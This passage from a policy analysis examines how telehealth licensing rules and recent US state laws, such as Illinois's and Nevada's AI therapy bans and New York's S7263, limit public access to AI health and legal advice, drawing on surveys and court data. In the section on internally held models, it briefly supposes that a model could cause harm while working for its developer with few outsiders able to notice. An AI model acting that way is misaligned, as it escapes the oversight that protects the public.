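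The results for compacts are mixed as well. Vakkalanka, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Permissive Telehealth State Licensure Policies Are Associated with Increased Telehealth Utilization*, analysed 141 million outpatient visits by Medicare patients. Before the pandemic, the odds that a visit was by out-of-state telehealth were 2.24 times as high in states that belonged to the physicians' compact as in other states. During the pandemic, they were 26 per cent lower in member states. Once almost every state had let out-of-state physicians treat patients there, membership added little for patients, so the later figure may mostly reflect other differences between states, such as how many people live near a border. The same differences could have inflated the earlier figure.

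A separate compact lets registered nurses work in any member state on a single licence. *The Nurse Licensure Compact's Effect on Telemedicine Usage* (Knee Regulatory Research Center, 2023), a preliminary analysis of 2019 insurance claims, found slightly more out-of-state telehealth in member states, but the difference could be due to chance. Nurses usually work alongside physicians, so the compact may have little effect while the physician still needs another licence.

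### What rural providers lost

Rural clinics may lose patients when city specialists begin treating them by video. Zhou and colleagues followed about 140,000 physicians and 4,800 hospitals between 2012 and 2018, as states joined the physicians' compact. Only urban physicians became more likely to obtain licences in other states. Their Medicare payments rose by 1.9 per cent, while rural physicians' fell by 5.6 per cent. Urban hospitals' revenue rose by 2.6 per cent, while rural hospitals' fell by 4.6 per cent.

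These percentages come from a working version of the study. The version that Zhou and colleagues published in 2024 also reports that services and payments shifted from rural to urban providers. It describes some patients replacing a local visit with a video call to a city provider, and others starting with a video call and later seeing the city provider in person.

The size of the rural losses is hard to explain by telehealth alone. The compact issued its first licences in April 2017, less than two years before the data end. Before the pandemic, Medicare patients used telehealth mainly at certain facilities and in designated areas, according to *From Expansion to Expiration*, a review of federal payment rules. Still, rural physicians in places with poor broadband lost nothing after their states joined, as one would expect if video calls were drawing patients away from rural physicians elsewhere.

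Rural patients may have gained even though their local providers lost. In the working version, deaths from pneumonia at rural hospitals fell by about 8 per cent. Fewer patients would mean fewer deaths, but patient numbers fell by only about 3 per cent. Deaths from most of the chronic diseases studied also fell among residents of rural counties, wherever they were treated. Zhou and colleagues suggest that rural staff had more time for each patient, or that hospitals worked harder to keep the patients they had. Quality fell slightly at the urban hospitals that gained business.

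These gains could reverse if a hospital loses so much revenue that it closes. Rural patients with a good internet connection could still call a specialist in the city, but would have to travel further in an emergency. Neighbours who never used telehealth would lose the local hospital without having benefited from the change.

### Patients who could not use an open border

A video visit requires a fast connection, a suitable device and the confidence to use them. Jorem and colleagues list poor rural broadband, limited digital skills, language barriers and a lack of privacy at home among the reasons telehealth reached so few new rural patients. Medicare also counts phone calls as telehealth, which helps people without a computer, but a dermatologist can't examine a rash by phone.

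Rural residents were among the heaviest users of out-of-state telehealth and also among the most likely to be unable to use it. Mehrotra and colleagues found that rural patients used out-of-state telehealth more often, but they compared only people with at least one telehealth visit, which leaves out rural patients who had none.

Poorer patients used out-of-state telehealth less. Among Medicare patients who used telehealth, 28 per cent of those who used it within their state also had Medicaid, compared with 17 per cent of those who used it across state lines. Hispanic patients made up 7.5 per cent of the first group and 3.4 per cent of the second. Where people live probably explains part of both gaps, since California and Texas have large Hispanic populations and very little out-of-state telehealth. Payment may explain some of the rest. A waiver lets a physician treat a patient in another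 state, but, as the Michigan researchers point out, an insurer or health system may still decline to cover or arrange the visit.

People without insurance hardly appear in this evidence because nearly all of these studies rely on insurance claims. Oh and Kleiner's survey did include uninsured people, but the paper does not report their results separately. The uninsured person with the rash would save time by seeing an out-of-state dermatologist by video, perhaps spending only $10 worth of time on the visit. Adding the full $140 fee would still bring the total to $150 for a visit worth only $80, so it would make no difference whether the border was open or closed.

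## Which rules now limit the public's direct use of AI for professional advice?

State laws on AI advice restrict the companies that offer chatbots and the professionals who use them, but leave people free to ask whatever they like. Similarly, when a telehealth waiver expired, patients could still legally call a doctor in another state, though the doctor might break the law by treating them. How much access the public loses depends on what companies may no longer build, sell or claim, which can differ greatly between laws that the news describes as "bans".

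### Illinois: no AI therapy without a therapist

Illinois has one of the clearest bans. Section 20 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which the governor signed on 1 August 2025, prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as any service "to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health.

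The word "improve" could cover almost anything, including a meditation app, but Section 35 narrows the ban. It exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help or educational material that is open to the public and does not claim to be therapy. General chatbots probably depend on this last exemption. If someone types that they have slept badly since their divorce, a general chatbot can probably still explain what helps with insomnia, suggest an exercise for anxious thoughts and describe how to find a therapist, though a company that sells an "AI therapist" may not offer the same conversation.

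Between these cases the law is unclear. The exemption's wording suits books and websites, and a court might not accept that a month of nightly conversations about one person's marriage is "self-help material". The act lists emotional support and reassurance as forms of therapeutic communication only in a clinical or professional setting, and a private conversation on a phone may not qualify.

The act also restricts what therapists may do with AI. They may use it to book appointments, send bills, keep notes and look for trends in anonymised data. Before AI records or transcribes a session, the client must agree in writing, and accepting an app's general terms of use does not count. A therapist may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, detect clients' emotions or hold therapeutic conversations with them. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

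So people in Illinois cannot get AI therapy through a therapist either. The therapist offers human therapy, perhaps with quicker paperwork. In the earlier model's terms, the law takes away V_AI, the value of direct use, and adds very little to V_pro, the value of a professional's help. The law's definition of a licensed professional also leaves out physicians. It therefore exempts psychiatrists from the limits on therapists' use of AI but, read literally, bans them from offering therapy, which legislators can hardly have intended.

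The state sets the fine after a hearing, based on the harm done, up to $10,000 per violation. The act does not define what counts as one violation. If an app has 1,000 users in Illinois, the maximum might be $10,000 if offering the app is a single violation, or $10 million if serving each user is a separate one. A small company would have to plan for the larger figure. The act does not give users a right to sue.

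The legislature's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR), which enforces the law, gave a second purpose. According to IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the law will protect patients while "also protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". Regulators rarely state this aim so openly. The safety concern may still be sincere, but the state expects these providers to benefit whether or not patients do.

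### Seven bans, or four?

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, November 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Some of these states forbid companies to offer AI therapy, as the title says, but others only forbid them to call it therapy.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) came first, taking effect in July 2025. It bars companies from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, and from stating or implying that an AI system can provide such care. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. A general chatbot that can discuss depression because it learned from a wide range of text is probably not "specifically programmed" to treat it. A company that hired psychologists and trained a model for that purpose would find that much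 harder to argue, even if its product were safer.

Nevada restricts therapists more than Illinois does, allowing them to use AI only for administrative work. Its public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists or social workers. The state must also publish information on how to find a licensed provider and on free or cheap services for people in a crisis, but the act does not create any new services.

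Maine's governor signed *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026. According to *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*, by the law firm Hooper Lundy, nobody in Maine may now provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional delivers it. The rule is similar to the one in Illinois.

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise forbids companies to offer mental health services unless a mental health professional provides them, with an exception for approved research. It counts peer supporters and unlicensed psychotherapists as professionals. An unlicensed person may therefore offer a service that a company may not offer through AI alone, even if the AI performs well in trials. This difference is hard to justify on grounds of training, though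 a human can at least notice that a client has stopped attending.

Vermont comes closer than the other states to making AI available through an intermediary. A professional may use AI tools that meet federal privacy rules if the professional reviews and approves the service, and may prescribe or recommend AI products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. The attorney general and private parties can sue companies that break the law. The statute has no exemption for self-help, but its definition of mental health services refers to therapeutic communications "and" therapeutic decisions. If courts read the "and" as requiring both, a chatbot that consoles people without deciding on a diagnosis or treatment might be lawful.

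Colorado and Tennessee allow much more. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), in force since August 2026, companies may not present an AI system as providing psychotherapy or as equivalent to a licensed therapist, or suggest that what users type is as confidential as a conversation with a therapist. The act exempts tools for self-help, coaching, journaling, mood tracking and similar uses if they do not diagnose or treat a disorder and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. Therapists face tighter limits. They may let AI converse with a client only if they take part at the same time, not if they just read the transcript afterwards.

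Tennessee's law, which is less than a page long, bars developers and deployers from advertising or representing that an AI system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional (LexBlog, 2026). People can sue over violations. Nebraska passed a similar rule in April 2026 and also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but it is not on Ruder's list of seven.

| State | What companies may not do | Ban on offering AI therapy? |
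|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offer therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Yes |
| Maine | Offer therapy that no licensed professional delivers | Yes |
| Nevada | Offer AI specifically programmed for mental health care, or claim that AI can provide it | Yes, for purpose-built systems |
| Vermont | Offer mental health services that no professional provides, except in approved research | Yes |
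| Colorado | Present AI as providing psychotherapy or as equivalent to a therapist | No |
| Tennessee | Advertise or represent AI as a qualified mental health professional | No |
| Nebraska | Present a chatbot as designed to provide professional mental health care | No |

On this reading, four states ban the service itself, or five if Ruder is right about Rhode Island. The count rises to seven or more if it includes every state that restricts the word "therapist." The difference matters to users because a law that only restricts what a service claims to be still lets them use it under another name.

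The two sides disagree mainly about what people would have without the chatbot. Senator Judy Amabile, a sponsor of Colorado's law, said in a statement from the Colorado House Democrats that chatbots must not replace certified providers, and mentioned lawsuits over deaths. She also warned of AI models that only claim to offer low-cost care. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that a ban could deny people a new form of safe and effective treatment before anyone has weighed the consequences. Amabile assumes that people will otherwise get human care, while the foundation assumes that the AI treatment works.

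### New York: liability for "substantive" advice

A legislature can also close off access without a ban, by making companies pay when their chatbots give advice. New York's S7263, a bill on chatbots that impersonate professionals, originally took this approach. Most of the debate about the bill concerns a version that legislators have since replaced.

The first Assembly draft, from March 2025, would have stopped chatbots from giving "any medical or psychological advice" (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A6545A*, 2025). A month later, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) instead barred a chatbot's proprietor from letting it give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would break the state's licensing laws if a human gave it. The professions covered included medicine, law, engineering and architecture.

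Under that test, a chatbot could probably have explained what causes rashes in general. Telling someone that their rash is contact dermatitis and that they should put steroid cream on it looks much more like a diagnosis, which requires a licence in New York. A chatbot could also have described what an eviction notice is, but it might have broken the rule by telling a tenant which defence to raise. Many useful answers fall between these examples, and the rule did not define "substantive".

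Anyone harmed could sue for actual damages, and for legal costs if the violation was wilful. Telling users that they were talking to a machine was no defence. The bill's supporters had a reason for this, since disclaimers are easy to add and people soon stop reading them, but it left companies liable even when they were honest about what the chatbot was.

Such a rule might close off more access than it appears to, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a medical answer is worth $40 to the user after allowing for expected harm, and earns the company two cents. If one answer in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit that costs the company $50,000, the expected cost is 50 cents an answer. The company loses 48 cents an answer on average, so it switches medical answers off, even though each one was worth far more to the user than it cost in lawsuits. If users paid for each answer, the company could add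 50 cents to the price, but a company offering a free chatbot cannot pass the cost on so easily.

The bill cleared a Senate committee 6–0 in February 2026, StateScoop reported. It already had qualified support from the New York State Bar Association's AI committee, which does not speak for the whole association. In its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), the bar committee argued that unregulated chatbots can mislead and harm the public, and that companies should be liable when a chatbot does what would be a crime for an unlicensed person. But it worried that one rule for professions as different as optometry and interior design would be hard to enforce and might discourage legitimate uses of AI. It wanted legislators to address one profession at a time, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake.

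Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who also runs an AI company, argued against the bill in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). He accepted that a chatbot with a made-up bar number is a real problem, but pointed out that a company could be liable without any false claim, even if its chatbot said in every message that it was not a lawyer. Roberts expected companies to disable anything close to legal help, which would hurt people who represent themselves in court most and might be a windfall for lawyers. The bill also made no exception for tools that lawyers use under their own supervision.

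Roberts argued less convincingly that the bill exempted the developers of models such as ChatGPT. The bill exempted developers who license their technology to another company, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, so it would have been a proprietor.

Legislators rewrote the bill on 26 May 2026, and the new version meets most of these objections. The New York State Senate's amended text removes the language on "substantive" advice. It bars operators from *knowingly* letting a chatbot impersonate a practitioner, real or fictitious, in a way that would be unlawful for a person. Operators are not liable if a user deliberately gets around their safeguards. The amendment also removes the private right to sue, so only the attorney general can enforce the rule, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Operators still cannot avoid liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine, but this now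 seems reasonable, because a chatbot that introduces itself as Dr Smith can mislead people despite a label at the top of the screen.

A chatbot that gives its view of a rash while making clear that it is a chatbot would probably be lawful under the new text. People would keep most of their direct access, but anyone misled by an impostor could no longer sue under the bill. Daily penalties could total about $5.5 million over a year of continuous violation, which a large AI company could pay but a small one might not survive.

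The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records no later action. The matching Assembly bill reached its third reading on 1 June. If both houses don't pass the bill by the end of 2026, when New York's two-year session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

New York passed a narrower law on companion chatbots in October. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that it prohibits a dozen kinds of unsafe feature for users under 18. The attorney general can seek damages or have the chatbot shut down. The law restricts access by age rather than by profession, and leaves adults free to decide for themselves.

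### Old laws and new chatbots

States do not always need a new statute to limit AI advice. Every state already forbids people to practise medicine without a licence, and Pennsylvania has used its licensing law to sue Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, over chatbots that presented themselves as medical professionals. If the state wins, companies will have to stop their chatbots from making such claims even in states that have passed no AI law. The public would lose less from a narrow ruling against fake licences, which would still let chatbots discuss symptoms. A ruling that discussing symptoms is itself unlicensed practice would restrict chatbots nearly as much as New York's first drafts would have.

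States can also use consumer protection law to limit AI products. Levy reports that in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot harmed children and deceived adults. Such cases can change a product everywhere, because a company may prefer one cautious version to fifty local ones. They also leave companies unsure for years about what is allowed, and a cautious company may remove useful features that no court would have objected to.

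### What companies restrict themselves

Companies also write their own rules. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have barred people from using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. ChatGPT continued to answer health and legal questions, and OpenAI said the chatbot's behaviour had not changed. The policy mainly affects people and businesses that pass on the chatbot's answers to others as professional advice. Anthropic similarly requires a qualified professional to review any medical or legal recommendations that businesses give consumers using its models. A start-up that wants to offer cheap legal letters must therefore pay a lawyer to review them, even though its customers can ask the underlying chatbot for a letter themselves.

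Restricted release limits public access further. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic withheld the model from the public so that these organisations could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Friedman's exception for harm to third parties fits this case well, since someone could use such a model to break into a hospital's computers. The programme can also make everyone who relies on the repaired software safer, but small organisations outside it have to wait for others to find the flaws in their software.

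Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would go further than limiting access to professionals, because nobody outside the company could use the model, even through a professional. The public would benefit only from what the company chose to make with it. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This is a serious objection, because a model can cause harm while working for its own developer, and fewer outsiders could notice.

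### Utah opens the door instead

Utah regulates mental health chatbots but lets the public use them. Its 2025 law, H.B. 452, requires these chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies may do with users' data. The New York bar committee cited it alongside the Illinois and Nevada laws as an example of states starting with mental health, but Utah's law leaves users much freer than Illinois's. In Illinois a purpose-built AI therapist is unlawful without a human therapist, while in Utah people may use one once they have been told it is AI. Utah's approach resembles Friedman's preference for informing people and letting them choose. It helps less with people who know they are talking to a machine and still trust it too much.

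Utah has also begun pilots in which AI renews or issues prescriptions. The state can suspend particular rules for a company for a limited time while officials watch the results. The first pilot, with the company Doctronic, started in early 2026 with renewals of about 190 common medicines. Renewing a blood pressure tablet that a physician has already chosen is easier than diagnosing a new rash, so good results with renewals would not justify letting AI make diagnoses. But the pilot saves patients a visit, and the state may learn how often the AI makes mistakes, which it could not learn from a ban.

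### Can a state restrict advice at all?

Advice is speech, so restrictions on it may conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided in March 2026, the US Supreme Court sided with a Colorado counsellor who challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors, which tries to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court held that the ban, as applied to talk therapy, restricted speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have reviewed it more strictly.

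States can therefore no longer count on courts to treat talk therapy as mere professional conduct. This helps companies challenge bans on AI therapy, but does not guarantee that they will win. Illinois forbids AI therapy whatever view the chatbot expresses, so the Court's objection to viewpoint discrimination does not obviously apply. A court would also have to decide whose speech a chatbot's answer is. Tennessee's rule looks safer than the Illinois one, because states have long been able to punish businesses for false claims about what they sell. If courts strike down bans on AI therapy but uphold limits on how companies label it, the public will keep most of its direct access.

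### What has happened so far

Apps began to leave Illinois soon after its law took effect. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that some therapy apps had blocked users in states with bans, while others made no changes and waited for the law to become clearer. The developer of Ash, a mental health app, blocked people in Illinois and urged them to complain to their legislators, arguing that the state had banned apps like Ash while leaving general chatbots free to do harm.

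Ash's makers have an interest in that argument, but it follows from the wording of the statutes. A person who loses a therapy app can open a general chatbot within a minute, for free, which is far easier than finding a therapist. Suppose the app was worth $40 to this person and the general chatbot is worth $25. The law then costs them $15 and sends no new client to a therapist. If the app was worse than the general chatbot and the person had not realised it, they gain. Reports of apps leaving don't show which outcome is more common, because they cover what companies withdrew, not what users did next. The study of expired telehealth waivers had the same gap.

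## Who uses AI directly for professional advice, and what else could they turn to?

Opponents of New York's original chatbot bill said it would hurt people who have nobody else to ask. *Claude on NY's Senate Bill S7263*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes this case in text written by Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. It argues that for a tenant with an eviction notice or a rural patient with worrying symptoms, the choice is "AI advice versus no advice at all". If so, they would lose the full value of the AI's advice, because they have nothing to replace it with. Claude's opinion is not neutral, since Anthropic could have been liable under the bill, but the claim can be partly checked against polls and court records.

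### Most people who ask about health are insured and want a quick answer

The health policy organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 American adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. In the previous year, 32 per cent had used AI for health information or advice, including 29 per cent who used it for physical health and 16 per cent for mental health. Many more had asked a health professional (80 per cent) or used a search engine (68 per cent).

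People without insurance used AI somewhat more. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* gives KFF's figures as 40 per cent of the uninsured and 31 per cent of the insured. But only 12 per cent of the adults in KFF's sample were uninsured, so their share of all AI health users was

(0.12 × 40) / (0.12 × 40 + 0.88 × 31) ≈ 0.15.

About 85 per cent of the users therefore had insurance. The gap between 40 and 31 could also be due to chance, because the sample included only about 180 uninsured people. A larger poll by the Pew Research Center in October 2025 gives better evidence that some gap exists. Healthcare Dive reported that 11 per cent of uninsured people in that poll often used AI for health information, compared with 7 per cent of insured people. It also reported that a difference remained after Pew allowed for age and income.

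Speed was the most common motive. In KFF's poll, 65 per cent of users said a major reason they used AI was to get quick information or support, and 41 per cent wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Fewer gave cost or lack of access as a major reason, but the share who did varied greatly by age and income.

| AI health users | Could not afford a provider | Had no regular provider or could not get an appointment |
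|---|---|---|
| All | 19% | 18% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 29% | 38% |
| Aged 50 and over | 12% | 6% |
| Household income under $40,000 | 32% | 25% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many people turn to AI because professional care is hard to get. If everyone who cited access also cited cost, 19 per cent of users had at least one of the two problems. If nobody cited both, 37 per cent did. This range equals 6 to 12 per cent of all adults, which is many millions of people but a minority of users.

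The estimate doesn't measure how many people have no fallback. A healthy 24-year-old with no regular doctor may be able to visit an urgent care clinic, while someone with insurance may face a charge too high to pay. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, reports that 22 per cent of adults said they used chatbots to get health information at little or no cost. That is about two thirds of everyone who used chatbots for health, but the question's wording doesn't separate people who like a free service from people who can't pay a doctor.

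Poorer people do not seem to use AI for health more than others do. KFF (2026) polled 2,480 adults in May 2026 for *Use of Social Media and AI For Health Information and Advice* and found that 29 per cent used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17 per cent in June 2024. The share was about three in ten across income groups. In Pew's June survey, 28 per cent of lower-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 48 per cent of upper-income adults. If three in ten adults with incomes under $40,000 use AI for health, and a third of those do so largely because of cost, then about one in ten adults at that income use it for that reason.

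### Closed offices and skipped visits

Gallup surveyed 5,660 adults between October and December 2025. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that, among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 14 per cent did so because they were unable to pay for a visit, 16 per cent because they could not access a provider, and 21 per cent because they had felt dismissed or ignored by one in the past (people could give several reasons). Inability to pay was a reason for 32 per cent of users in households earning less than $24,000 and 2 per cent of those in households earning $180,000 or more.

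West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) also reports that 42 per cent wanted help outside normal business hours and 27 per cent did not want to pay for a visit. Many of the 42 per cent resemble the insured person who notices a rash at eleven at night. They can see a doctor, but not until morning, so without AI they might spend the night worrying or make an unnecessary trip to the emergency department.

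The 27 per cent are harder to classify. Someone who could pay $140 but thinks the visit is worth only $80 will stay at home, just like someone who does not have the money. Counting only people who cannot pay understates how many would go without the visit. People who felt dismissed by a doctor may likewise be able to get another appointment but expect little from it.

Fourteen per cent of recent users also said in Gallup's survey that they had skipped seeing a provider because of what AI told them. By their own account, they would otherwise have gone, so a restriction might lead some of them to see a provider. Whether that would help them depends on how many were right not to go.

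Two figures published with this result need care. Raynes and Maese estimate that 14 million people skipped a visit, but West Health estimates that 66 million people use AI for health, and 14 per cent of that is about 9 million. The larger estimate seems to be based on a larger group of users. West Health also says that 84 per cent of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider". The wording in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* suggests that these users answered no when asked whether they had avoided a visit because of AI information. Someone who never meant to see a doctor would also have answered no.

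KFF asked about follow-up more directly. Of the people who had used AI for physical health, 58 per cent said they later saw a doctor or other provider about it. Of those who had used it for mental health, 42 per cent said they later saw a mental health professional. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) gives the shares who did *not* follow up, 42 per cent for physical health and 58 per cent for mental health, so news reports can appear to contradict each other.

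Young adults who used AI for physical health were less likely than users overall to see a doctor afterwards. KFF found that 36 per cent of people aged 18 to 29 had used AI for this purpose, and that 21 per cent of the age group had used it and not seen a doctor afterwards. So nearly six in ten young users did not follow up, compared with 42 per cent of users of all ages. Some could not get an appointment, and others presumably learned that their problem, such as a sore throat, needed no treatment.

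### Mental health: more young and uninsured users

People who ask AI about mental health are more likely to lack other help. In KFF's March poll, 30 per cent of uninsured adults had done so in the past year, compared with 14 per cent of insured adults, a gap too large to be easily explained by chance. By the same calculation as before, uninsured people made up about 23 per cent of these users. Among Black adults, 21 per cent had asked AI about mental health, compared with 19 per cent of Hispanic adults and 12 per cent of white adults. Among adults under 30, 28 per cent had done so, compared with 8 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Age explains part of the insurance gap, because young adults are more often uninsured.

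Some people who turn to AI for comfort may not think of it as health advice. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for Pew in February and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five did.

Insurance is also less likely to secure mental health care than care for physical illness, because psychiatrists are scarce in many counties and often do not accept it. If a state bans AI therapy without adding clinicians, many former users will join a waiting list or give up. But a shortage in a county does not mean that a particular user tried and failed to find a therapist, and KFF did not report separate reasons for using AI for mental health. Some users may be able to see a therapist but be too embarrassed to call. In a Gallup survey, 18 per cent of recent users gave embarrassment as a reason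 for asking AI about health in general.

### Law: more unmet need, but few people rely on AI alone

Poor Americans with a legal problem often have very little alternative to AI. The Legal Services Corporation distributes federal money to local legal aid organisations. Its report *The Justice Gap* (2022) estimates that low-income Americans received no help or not enough help for 92 per cent of their civil legal problems. The figure predates ChatGPT, so the need existed before chatbots could help meet it. It also includes problems for which people got some help but needed more, so the share with no help at all is lower.

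Free legal help is scarce even for those who qualify and ask for it. The *LSC Budget Request FY 2027* says that legal aid organisations turn away 49 per cent of eligible applicants, or 1.8 million people a year. Of those they help, 29 per cent get full representation and the rest get advice or a brief service, so roughly 15 of every 100 eligible applicants get a lawyer for the whole case. Few people earning $25,000 a year could pay a lawyer for long, but a single person earning more than $19,950 does not qualify for legal aid, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *LSC says $2 billion needed to address low-income Americans' unmet civil legal needs*.

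The most direct evidence on what else people with legal problems use comes from Britain. The legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026, and JUSTICE reported the results in *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. Of the 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute, 233 (16.3 per cent) had asked a chatbot for help. Only 6 per cent of the chatbot users, about 14 people, had used AI alone. The average chatbot user used 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else.

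Nearly all of the chatbot users had another source of help, such as relatives, search engines or government websites, though it was often something less than a lawyer. Only 33.9 per cent of them had consulted a solicitor, compared with 44.6 per cent of the others, but the chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have gone to the free service Citizens Advice or a legal helpline. Some people who had a lawyer used AI to translate the lawyer's emails or to check whether the service was reasonable. If AI were available only through lawyers, these clients would lose that second opinion.

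JUSTICE recruited people through an online panel, which excludes anyone offline. Even within this group, chatbot users were younger and more often male and employed than other people with legal problems. They do not look like the people with the greatest unmet need.

United States court records show a sharp rise in people suing without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, and found that the self-represented share rose from a long-run average of 11 per cent to 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se*, an analysis of about 2.8 million filings, found a similar rise in self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.3 to 16.9 per cent. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports about 23,000 new self-represented suits a year between 2005 and 2022, and 41,490 in 2025.

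Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent from early 2026. They do not claim to prove that AI caused the rise in self-representation, since everyone got access to the models at the same time and there is no unaffected group to compare against.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debt grew, and that it steepened in 2025 while federal agencies were bringing fewer lawsuits on the public's behalf. It adds that the self-represented share grew from 10 to 14 per cent between 2008 and 2012, before chatbots, when many people were in financial trouble. These are reasonable alternative explanations for part of the increase. The essay's concern about false positives from the detector is less convincing, because the detector flagged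 only one of about 800 complaints written before the AI period. If people edit AI text until the detector misses it, the true share of complaints containing AI text is higher than 18 per cent.

The records do not show whether the new litigants could have hired a lawyer. Suits by people with lawyers rose by nearly 8 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to Georgetown's essay. One would expect a fall if AI had mainly persuaded people to drop their lawyers, so the rise suggests that many of the new litigants would not otherwise have sued. They are not necessarily poor, though. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes a Google engineering manager who used AI to draft and file his own complaints.

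Federal courts are also a poor place to look for tenants facing eviction, because state and local courts handle more than 90 per cent of civil cases, including most evictions, and filing a federal suit costs $405. Even if AI caused the whole increase of about 18,000 federal suits a year, that would equal only 1 per cent of the 1.8 million people legal aid organisations turn away.

### What would people do without it?

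None of these surveys can show what people would do if they couldn't use AI. A user who says "I couldn't afford a doctor" has given a reason for using the chatbot, but without the chatbot they might have borrowed the money, asked a pharmacist or done nothing. People are also poor at predicting their own behaviour. When telehealth waivers ended, many patients stopped seeing their doctor altogether, even though they could still travel to see the same doctor in person. To find out what AI users would do, researchers would need a difference-in-differences study that followed individual users through a restriction such as the one in Illinois.

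Without direct access to AI, many people would probably turn to another free source, such as social media. In KFF's May poll, 40 per cent of adults with incomes of $40,000 or less used social media for health information at least monthly. Among uninsured adults who used it for health, 32 per cent said a major reason was having no regular provider or being unable to afford one. Only 36 per cent of people who used social media for health checked what they read with a doctor most or all of the time. Restricting AI might lead these people to get more advice from strangers with the same condition.

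They might also keep using AI without opening a chatbot. Among the recent users in Gallup's survey, 55 per cent had got health information from AI built into web searches, such as the summaries Google puts above its results. A rule that covers only chatbots would still let people get health information this way.

### People who do not use AI

Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 per cent of American adults use chatbots, so about half would lose nothing directly if chatbots were restricted. The share was 41 per cent among people with lower incomes, 66 per cent among those with upper incomes and 23 per cent among people aged 65 and over. A poor person who uses AI may have more to lose from a ban than a rich one, but poor people are less likely to use it, which qualifies the claim that a ban would fall mainly on them.

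Six in ten people who don't use chatbots said lack of interest was a major reason, while fewer than a third said not knowing how was one. Some probably use AI without counting it, since 60 per cent of all adults read AI summaries in search results. About one in five non-users thought they were at least somewhat likely to start using a chatbot within a year. A restriction would take nothing from them today, but it could block advice they would otherwise have started to use.

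## Do people do better with AI alone or through a professional?

How much a person loses when access to AI is restricted depends on how the AI's help compares with what they would use instead. The relevant comparisons are AI against a web search or no help, AI against a professional, and professionals who use AI against those who don't. Researchers have run trials on parts of each comparison, mostly in medicine and mostly with models that companies have since replaced.

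### AI or a web search

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford published the best-known trial in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave 1,298 members of the public invented medical scenarios covering ten conditions, and asked what was wrong and what to do about it. They randomly assigned some people to use a chatbot and let the rest use any other method, which for most was a search engine. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the models working alone identified the right condition in 94.9 per cent of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. People using search engines did so in more than 40 per cent, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. In this trial, a ban on chatbots would have slightly improved the average diagnosis, because people would have used search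 engines instead.

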